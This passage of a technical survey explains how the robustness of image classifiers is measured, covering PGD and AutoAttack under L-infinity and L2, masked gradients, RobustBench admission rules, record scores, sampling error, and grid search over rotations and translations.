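NP-hardness describes how running time grows on the worst networks that anyone could construct. A particular trained network may still be easy to check, and programs do check some small ones exactly. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) states that its hardness proofs pick networks without regard to how likely they are to arise in practice. Soltanalian tests whether the hard cases depend on precisely tuned weights by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight, where the original weights are at most 1 in size. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, every exact method is still slow, on average over the noise, for at least some starting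 networks. He adds that this doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to check.

Finding the exact maximum is difficult largely because of the number of inputs. For a small network with three inputs and 32 ReLU units, Soltanalian could find it by checking 8,436 candidate points, because the output is linear between the points where a unit switches on or off. The number of candidates grows rapidly with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. This method doesn't work for rotations and translations, because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle. However, a grid over their three parameters stays small whatever the size of the image. Engstrom and colleagues use 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations per image.

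## Attack experiments under L-infinity and L2

Nearly every published robust accuracy under L-infinity or L2 comes from an attack, so it is an upper bound on the true value. The bound can be far too high if the attack searches poorly. One defence from 2018 had more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet in its inventors' tests but 0% in a later test.

### Projected gradient descent

The most common white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues popularised in 2018 for both testing and adversarial training. It searches the ball for an image on which the loss is high, since a high loss usually goes with a wrong label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

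1. Start at the original image x₀, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss, which has one entry for each pixel value.
3. Take a step of size η in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the image has left the ball, or a pixel value has left the range from 0 to 1, move the image back to an allowed one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

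The norm determines both the direction of the step and the way back into the ball. Over a short distance the loss is almost linear in the pixel values, so the best small step is the one that works best against a linear classifier. Under L-infinity, that step moves every value by the full η, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. The attack then clips each value separately so that it stays within ε of the original:

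$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\; x_0-\varepsilon,\; x_0+\varepsilon\big)$$

Under L2, the step is proportional to the gradient. The attack divides the gradient by its own L2 norm to give the step a length of η. If the perturbation δ = x − x₀ is then longer than ε, the attack shrinks it to length ε and keeps its direction:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

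In both cases a final clip keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. It can't push the image out of the ball, because the original values already lie in that range.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, 100 and 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the gradient of the loss stays at (3, −4) throughout. Under L-infinity, with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, the first step gives 102 and 118. Both values change by the same amount, even though the loss is more sensitive to the second. After four steps the values are 108 and 112. A fifth step would give 110 and 110, which exceeds the budget, so clipping returns them to 108 and 112.

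Under L2, the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is 127.5 levels. The gradient has length 5, so a step of 25 levels changes the values by 15 and −20, from 100 and 120 to 115 and 100. After five steps they are 175 and 20, a distance of 125 from the start. The sixth step gives 190 and 0, a distance of 150, which exceeds the budget, so the attack shrinks the perturbation to 85% of its length and ends at 176.5 and 18.

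### Step size, restarts and loss

The evaluator has to make several choices when running PGD, and a bad choice makes the classifier look more robust than it is. With a step size of ε/100, PGD needs 100 steps to get from the centre of the ball to its edge. If the step size is large, it keeps jumping over the best points. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, against four adversarially trained networks. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value that a better search reached, so adding steps doesn't necessarily make the attack stronger.

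The loss over the ball can have many separate peaks, and a single PGD run may end at a low one. Evaluators therefore often restart PGD from several random points and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. The most compute-intensive evaluation that Croce and Hein encountered used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient computations per image.

The choice of loss can matter far more. A network gives each class i a score zᵢ (its logit) and predicts the class with the highest score. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores to probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes the predicted class, but it can make an attack that uses this loss fail.

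For example, scores of 10, 8 and 5, with the first class correct, give that class a probability of about 0.88, and the gradient is usable. If the scores are 1,000, 800 and 500, the probability differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to step in.

A CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, and an attack with the cross-entropy loss only reduced it to 79.67%. The same loss worked much better when Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant before running PGD.

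They also proposed a loss that is immune to the problem, the difference-of-logits ratio. It compares the score of the correct class with that of its strongest rival, the highest-scoring wrong class, and divides the difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest of all the scores:

$$\text{ratio loss} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{highest}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

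The loss is negative while the classifier is right and becomes positive when the predicted label changes. The denominator cancels any rescaling of the scores, so both sets above give −2/5 = −0.4. Against the Atzmon defence, a version of this loss reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

That version is targeted, meaning that the attack tries to produce one particular wrong label, t. It replaces the highest score among the wrong classes with zₜ, and its denominator is the highest score minus the average of the third and fourth highest. With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class. Trying nine targets in turn was almost always stronger than using the untargeted loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, and for one defence it lowered accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

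### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack and fixed all their settings in advance, so the result doesn't depend on how well an evaluator tunes them. The attacks run in this order:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, one run of 100 steps.
2. **Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss**, 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, on ImageNet nine of 999.
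3. **FAB** (fast adaptive boundary), which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the decision boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it ends with is within the budget. It also uses nine targets and 100 steps each.
4. **Square Attack**, a black-box attack that makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses the classifier's scores but no gradients, and it may query the classifier 5,000 times per image.

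Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the highest loss has changed since that check. After halving, it resumes from the best image so far. Each step also adds a quarter of the previous movement.

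The improved loss strengthens the attack more than the improved step size does. On 43 classifiers trained for L-infinity robustness, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD with the same loss left 54.00%. Auto-PGD with the ratio loss left 48.53%. Under L2, the choice of loss made little difference.

Croce and Hein's results for a 2020 defence by Kim and Wang show how the sequence works on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at L-infinity 8/255, with each attack running only on images that survived the previous ones. The classifier correctly classifies 9,151 images before any attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy breaks 3,487 of these and leaves 5,664 for the ratio-loss attack. The ratio-loss attack alone would leave 3,593 images on the whole test set, so at most that many go on to FAB. FAB alone would leave 3,541, so at most that many go on to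 Square Attack. At the end, 3,422 images remain, a robust accuracy of 34.22%, compared with the 57.23% reported in the defence's own paper. FAB, the best single attack, missed at least 119 images that another attack broke.

The order of the attacks affects the computing time but not the final count. The attacks need to differ because each one fails badly on some classifier. The table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 defences under each attack, with each defence named after the first author of the paper that proposed it. The L-infinity budget is either 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal.

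| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon, 2019 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang, 2020 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan, 2020 | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
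| Xiao, 2020 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the first defence, plain adversarial training, the three gradient attacks gave robust accuracies within half a point of each other. On the other defences, choosing the wrong attack would have overestimated robust accuracy by up to 89 points. The ratio-loss attack was the most dependable, and its estimate was within 12 points of the best attack's on all 49 classifiers in the study.

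AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of those 49 classifiers. The difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the remaining case, the evaluation with 36,000 gradient computations per image gave 52.81%, while AutoAttack gave 52.84% using at most about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. Some of the overestimates came from papers that had tried to follow the published evaluation guidelines.

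For one MNIST classifier at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96% on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound of 93.32%. The attack therefore failed on at most 64 of the 10,000 images for which an adversarial example exists. However, that classifier was trained to make such proofs possible, and most networks have no lower bound nearly as close. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

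### How weak attacks inflated early results

Before a standard test existed, researchers chose their own attacks, and their choice could determine which defence looked best. Dong and colleagues ran many attacks on the same set of CIFAR-10 classifiers, with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. The classifiers included an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and ADP, a defence that combines several networks trained to give diverse predictions.

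| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 87.3% | 94.1% |
| Many gradient steps on a substitute network | 70.3% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| One gradient step | 21.6% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Many gradient steps | 0.0% | 48.3% | 12.2% |
| Black-box search using output probabilities | 0.0% | 48.6% | 2.4% |

The attack in the second row computes its perturbations on another network and transfers them. All three classifiers, including the undefended one, appear about equally robust under this attack. The one-step attack shows that the ordinary network is vulnerable, but the two defences are tied. They differ only in the last two rows, by 36 and 46 points.

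Many published defences had the same weakness as ADP. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 with claims of robustness against white-box attacks but no proof. Seven worked largely by making gradients useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set in the original papers.

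| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Removing and restoring image detail | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Plain adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on useless gradients. Its claimed robustness held up under attack, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Adding thermometer encoding reduced robust accuracy to at most 30%, although earlier results had suggested an increase to 80%. The network was vulnerable to stronger attacks because it had been trained against a weak one.

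### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

A classifier has masked gradients when perturbations that fool it exist but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence causes it, and they describe three ways it happens.

A defence can make gradients missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues use the real encoding to compute the classifier's output, but replace it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. This gradient is approximate, but good enough over many steps. Using the smooth replacement in both computations worked much worse, and in one case not at all.

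A defence can make gradients random. The resizing defence in the table randomly changes the size and position of the image before classifying it, so a perturbation that works for one random draw may fail for the next. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Averaging over ten draws per step was enough to reduce accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031 against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. When the resizing defence was proposed, attacking a larger set of random choices was dismissed as computationally impossible.

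Finally, a defence can pass the image through a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to "purify" each input, step by step, before the network classifies it. Since purification changes the image only a little, Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if purification left the image unchanged. Defense-GAN, a related defence on MNIST, was the one they only partly defeated, and it kept 55% accuracy.

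All of these are adaptive attacks, designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. An inventor who claims that a defence is robust has to rule out every such attack, because a single one that works disproves the claim. Other people also have a stronger motive to break the defence than its inventors do. Croce and colleagues note that by 2020 many new papers included adaptive attacks, but that Tramèr and others still broke many of those defences with better attacks.

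Some symptoms of masked gradients are visible in ordinary test results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

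ADP shows the second symptom in the table above, with lower accuracy under a black-box attack (2.4%) than under a white-box one (12.2%). Thermometer encoding with adversarial training also showed it in the paper that introduced the defense, with 67% accuracy under perturbations transferred from another network and 80% under the paper's white-box attack.

The five checks are useful for detecting a bad evaluation, but a classifier can pass them all and still have masked gradients, so passing is weak evidence that an evaluation is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient proof, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

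### What RobustBench admits

The maintainers of the RobustBench leaderboard run AutoAttack themselves and don't rely on the scores in the original papers. They exclude three kinds of classifier that AutoAttack can't test reliably:

- classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, such as those that round or encode their inputs. Gradient attacks fail on them, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
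- classifiers with random components. Averaging the gradient over random draws often works against them, but not always.
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input, as some purifying defences do. Computing gradients through the whole process is very difficult or very expensive.

These rules exclude most defences of the kind that Athalye and colleagues broke, along with any of that kind that might work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the leaderboard and promise to drop the rules once reliable standard tests exist for such classifiers. They add that randomness can improve robustness and helps some methods to prove it. The record scores therefore apply only to deterministic networks with usable gradients. The rules seem reasonable for a ranking, since broken defences would probably top a leaderboard that accepted everything.

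Some classifiers satisfy the rules, but AutoAttack still overestimates their robust accuracy. The Xiao defence showed the black-box symptom again, as Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient attacks had finished. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The defence's paper had claimed 52.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack, which runs last, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

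The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved on each classifier. For the three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, other attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points more than AutoAttack did. This agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because the other evaluation extended AutoAttack with one more gradient attack, and similar attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. *AutoAE*, a method for assembling attacks automatically, also draws on the components of AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) presents it as an improvement on Croce and Hein's hand-picked sequence and tests it on RobustBench classifiers.

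### Record scores

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255 has risen by about 31 percentage points since the first adversarially trained networks. The table gives the accuracy of some leading classifiers under AutoAttack or, for 2020 and 2021, under the best attack known at the time.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
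| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

All of these use some form of adversarial training, and much of the progress has come from additional training images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of network that usually needs a lot of data, on 50 million images from a generative model, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself. A smaller version of their network scored 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on the original images alone, and 73.77% when 90% of its training images were generated. The largest version, trained for five times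 as many passes through the data as their standard run, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy.

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the internal features of a network that is already adversarially trained. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted the leaderboard's entries in July 2026 and found MeanSparse versions at the top for all the usual budgets. Their robust accuracy is 75.28% under L-infinity and 87.28% under L2 on CIFAR-10, and 62.12% on ImageNet.

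The record seems unchanged since then, but the leaderboard may not reflect the latest research. Its most recent classifier dates from 2024, and it omits some published work. The highest clean accuracy in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 L-infinity count is 95.23%, so the count can't include the network of Wu and colleagues, which reaches 95.76%. A more robust classifier could exist outside the leaderboard, and a stronger attack could still lower the scores of those on it.

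### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with that of an ordinary network. Bunzel compared the two for the 186 classifiers on four RobustBench leaderboards. The last two columns give the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from the best ordinary classifier on the same dataset and from an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

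| Leaderboard | Classifiers | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Versus best ordinary | Versus similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

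The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier robust. The best ordinary classifiers use different designs, and often far more training data, so a comparison with them also reflects those differences. Bunzel tries to separate out classifiers trained on extra data, but the best ImageNet score is 91.00% with or without them, which suggests that the filter doesn't remove much.

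The comparison by network design has its own weakness, because it uses a substitute design for 94 of the 184 classifiers it covers. Using only exact matches changes the CIFAR-10 averages by about half a point and reduces the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.47 to 13.96 points. With or without the substitutes, the typical robust classifier makes about seven or eight more errors per hundred unmodified CIFAR-10 images than a comparable ordinary network under the L-infinity budget, and about four more under the L2 budget.

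These averages cover different sets of classifiers, so they can't show how much harder L-infinity is than L2 for any one network. They also include old and weak entries. The ten most robust classifiers on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, so the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk as robust accuracy has risen. On ImageNet, the ten most robust classifiers average 77.94% clean accuracy, which is 4.56 points below the median ordinary classifier in Bunzel's reference list without extra data and 13.06 points below the best.

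### Sampling error and shortened attacks

Even a perfect attack would give slightly different results on different samples of test images. If a classifier scores a share p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Test images | Margin at 70% robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 2,500 | ±1.8 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points |

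Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for ImageNet, so the 27.6% robust accuracy they report for an L-infinity classifier has a margin of sampling error of about plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. Testing more images would reduce this error but would not correct for a weak attack, which can only make the measured accuracy too high.

When two classifiers are tested on the same images, only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. MeanSparse leads the network of Wu and colleagues by 0.31 points, or about 31 images out of 10,000. If the two classifiers disagree on 1,000 images, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 32 images. Their order could easily reverse on another test set of the same kind, but MeanSparse's lead over the 2021 result of 66.56% is far too large to be chance.

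The full AutoAttack takes a lot of compute on a large network, so some researchers shorten it. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, used 40 steps instead of 100, left out FAB and tested a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. The scores were about 0.5 points higher than on the leaderboard. Wang attributes the difference to borderline images that are still classified correctly after the shorter attack. That is plausible, but the 2,500 images may also have been slightly easier than average. Wang tested every classifier on the same images, so an easy sample would have raised all the scores.

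A bias of half a point matters little when all the classifiers in a comparison share it, but it matters more when a result from a shortened test is compared with one from a full test. Wang reports 76.4% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a new final layer, which is above the MeanSparse record, but the two numbers come from different tests. The lead is also smaller than the margin of error, which is about 1.7 points on 2,500 images.

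The new layer also masks gradients, as Wang acknowledges. It compares each image with class averages that it computes partly from the other images in the batch, using the network's own provisional labels, so a small perturbation can cause an abrupt change. To get around this, Wang attacks two smoother substitutes for the classifier, transfers the resulting adversarial images to the real one, and also runs Square Attack. This is a serious attempt at an adaptive attack, but Wang also invented the defence, and so far nobody else has checked the 76.4% with an attack of their own.

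## Exhaustive search over rotations and translations

Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in a 2017 paper, revised in 2019. The grid combines 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five evenly spaced shifts along each axis, for a total of 775 settings. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels all 775 versions correctly. The search takes much less computation than AutoAttack, whose last stage alone may query the classifier 5,000 times per image.

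### Results for ordinary networks

The table gives the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on each dataset. "Random" means one random transformation per image, and "worst" means the worst setting on the grid.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Random shift | 98.61% | 88.54% | 73.24% |
| Worst shift | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| Random rotation | 95.68% | 75.36% | 67.90% |
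| Worst rotation | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |
| Random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst rotation and shift | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Within these ranges, rotations reduce accuracy more than shifts on all three datasets, and combining them can reduce it far more than either alone. On MNIST, the worst shift lowers accuracy by 9.5 points and the worst rotation by 28.3. Even if these losses fell on entirely different images, about 61% of the images would still be classified correctly under every shift and every rotation on the grid applied separately, but only 26.02% are classified correctly across the full grid. At least 35% of the test images are therefore misclassified only when a rotation and a shift are combined.

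Some of the networks' robustness to translation comes from the standard training recipes for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which crop each training image at random and so move the object around in the frame. When Engstrom and colleagues trained without cropping, accuracy under the worst shift fell from 66.17% to 46.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.42% to 45.17% on ImageNet. On the full grid, the ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 31.42% to 16.52%.

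Classifiers misclassify most images at only a few of the 775 settings, but they misclassify a substantial minority at a fifth or more. The errors are also scattered across the settings. A classifier may be right about a photograph at 10 degrees, wrong at 12 and right again at 14, so testing only the largest rotation would miss many errors.

### Gradient search, random search and the grid

PGD, the standard attack for L-infinity and L2, also works on rotations and translations in principle. Bilinear interpolation is differentiable almost everywhere, so the attack can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the two shifts. Engstrom and colleagues ran this attack for 200 steps from a random start, with each step 1% of the parameter's range. They compared it with grid search and with an attack that tries ten random settings and keeps the one worst for the classifier. In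 the table, "augmented" networks were trained on randomly rotated and shifted images.

| Network | Clean | One random setting | Gradient, 200 steps | Worst of ten random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.78% | 98.33% | 95.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
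| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02% | 90.92% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.90% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96% | 68.60% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, a gradient attack with 200 steps was about as effective as trying one random rotation and translation. Trying ten was more effective than the gradient attack on every network in the table, and it doesn't require access to the classifier's weights.

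Random sampling beats the gradient attack here because of the shape of the loss. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift for a few images, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. An attack that climbs from a random start stops at the nearest peak, where the classifier is often still right. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction. Athalye and colleagues list random sampling beating a gradient attack as one of the symptoms of masked gradients, but these networks have no defence that could mask them.

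The loss over an L-infinity ball also has many local maxima, but earlier experiments found that their values are similar, so it matters less which one the attack reaches. The number of dimensions plausibly explains the difference, since an attack that can change 3,072 pixel values nearly always has some direction that still raises the loss, while one limited to three rotation and translation parameters may not.

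Ten random guesses work well on images with many failing settings and badly on the rest. If a classifier fails on an image at a share q of the settings, k independent guesses find a failure with probability

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If q is the share of an image's transformations that cause an error, ten random guesses have an 89% chance of finding one when q is 20%, but only a 10% chance when q is 1%. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's errors are spread unevenly across images. It is wrong on about 39% of random transformations. If every image had that same error rate, the network would classify fewer than 1% of images correctly on all ten guesses, but it does so for 20.13%. Many of those images are misclassified under only a small share of transformations, which the grid search finds.

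Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, confirmed that gradient search is a weak attack on networks trained against it. One of their CIFAR-10 networks trained this way had a clean accuracy of 91.83%. Its accuracy was 89.87% under the gradient attack and 69.74% under grid search, so testing it with only the gradient attack would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 20 points.

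### How close the grid comes to the true value

Grid accuracy is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a classifier can be right at 10 and 12 degrees and wrong at 11. The CIFAR-10 grid uses shifts of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, so it omits shifts of exactly one or two pixels. Only a proof that covers the whole range of angles and shifts can rule out errors between grid points.

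To measure the effect of the grid spacing, Yang and colleagues repeated some tests on a finer grid of 7,500 settings, with ten shifts in each direction and 75 angles. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points for three CIFAR-10 networks, with the largest drop from 68.14% to 65.69%. It fell by 1.4 to 2.3 points on CIFAR-100 and by less than one point on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They considered these drops small enough to keep using the 775 settings.

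That seems fair for comparing training methods whose scores differ by ten points or more, but the check is weaker support for treating the grid as exact. The finer grid needn't contain the coarser one's points, so scores could drop a little further if an image counted as an error whenever the network misclassified it at any point on either grid. Also, all the networks in the check were trained on the worst of ten random transformations, so the result may not hold for other networks. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a more thorough search would hardly matter because the score is already only 2.80%.

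The check also left out ImageNet, where the original grid moves in steps of 12 pixels and so includes no pure shift of one to eleven pixels. Later experiments on other ImageNet networks found many failures at shifts that small. Small rotations partly fill the gap, since turning an image by two degrees moves a pixel 100 pixels from the centre by about 3.5 pixels. Still, the true value for the ordinary ImageNet network could be some way below 31.42%.

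For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, differences between runs and set-ups matter more than the grid spacing. Yang and colleagues trained a similar network five times and got an average accuracy of 9.52% on the same grid, with 92.11% clean accuracy. In their border-filling experiments, Engstrom and colleagues report 8.08% for a network with the same clean accuracy as the one that scored 2.80%, and they don't explain the difference. It is therefore safer to summarize the accuracy of these networks on the grid as below 10% than as 2.80%.

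### Borders and padding

The errors might come from the lost content or the black borders rather than the movement itself. To test the first explanation, Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on images with a black margin, which keeps all of the content in view. Lost content can't be the main cause, because the CIFAR-10 network still got only 6.55% right on the full grid, and the ImageNet network got 15.38%, about half the score without the margin.

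The second explanation is partly right, because training does make the networks depend on a particular kind of border. The table below gives results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on random rotations and shifts and tested on the grid with black and with mirrored borders.

| Training | Grid, black borders | Grid, mirrored borders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.08% | 5.37% |
| Augmented, black borders | 59.87% | 40.55% |
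| Augmented, mirrored borders | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Augmented, random choice of the two | 56.95% | 52.60% |

Changing the border lowers the augmented networks' accuracy by 12 to 19 points, although the object moves in the same way. Training on both kinds of border recovers most of the lost accuracy. The ordinary network does badly with either border, so black corners don't explain its failures.

### Training and voting

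Engstrom and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on rotated and shifted images, in two ways. Augmentation applies one random transformation to each training image. Worst-of-ten training applies ten random transformations to each image, runs the classifier on all ten results and trains on the one with the highest loss. This form of adversarial training takes about six times as long as ordinary training, whereas searching the whole grid at every step would take hundreds of times as long. Each table cell lists clean accuracy and then grid accuracy.

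| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.31% / 26.02% | 92.62% / 2.80% | 75.96% / 31.42% |
| Augmentation | 99.53% / 95.79% | 90.02% / 58.90% | 65.96% / 32.90% |
| Augmentation, wider range | 99.34% / 96.95% | 88.83% / 61.69% | 66.19% / 33.86% |
| Worst of ten | 99.48% / 97.32% | 91.34% / 69.17% | 76.14% / 52.76% |
| Worst of ten, wider range | 99.42% / 97.88% | 91.00% / 71.15% | 74.64% / 50.23% |

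The wider range includes rotations up to 40 degrees and translations up to about 13% of the image size, which exceed the limits used in the test. Augmentation nearly solves the problem on MNIST. On ImageNet, it lowers clean accuracy by ten points and raises accuracy on the grid by only 1.5 points, while worst-of-ten training raises accuracy on the grid by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy.

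A classifier can also label several randomly transformed copies of an image, each rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and return the most common label. For the worst-of-ten networks with the wider range, this voting raised grid accuracy from 71.15% to 81.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.23% to 56.23% on ImageNet. The best ImageNet score, 56.45%, came from the narrower range.

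Voting doesn't help every network. It lowered the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy on the grid from 26.02% to 18.80%, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network lost 12 points of clean accuracy while gaining five on the grid. Voting may further rotate an image that the attacker has already turned by 30 degrees, to 45 degrees, which could explain why networks trained on wider ranges generally gain more. Voting also makes the classifier random, so the scores depend partly on chance.

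Yang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalizes different outputs for an image and its transformed version. They also tested a rotation-equivariant network, designed so that rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates the internal features in the same way. Their CIFAR-10 results use the 775-setting grid, and each is an average over five training runs.

| Network and training | Clean | Grid |
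|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| Equivariant | 93.39% | 16.85% |
| Ordinary, augmentation | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| Equivariant, random rotations | 93.08% | 71.64% |
| Ordinary, worst of ten | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Ordinary, worst of ten and penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% |
| Ordinary, gradient attack and penalty | 89.98% | 78.93% |

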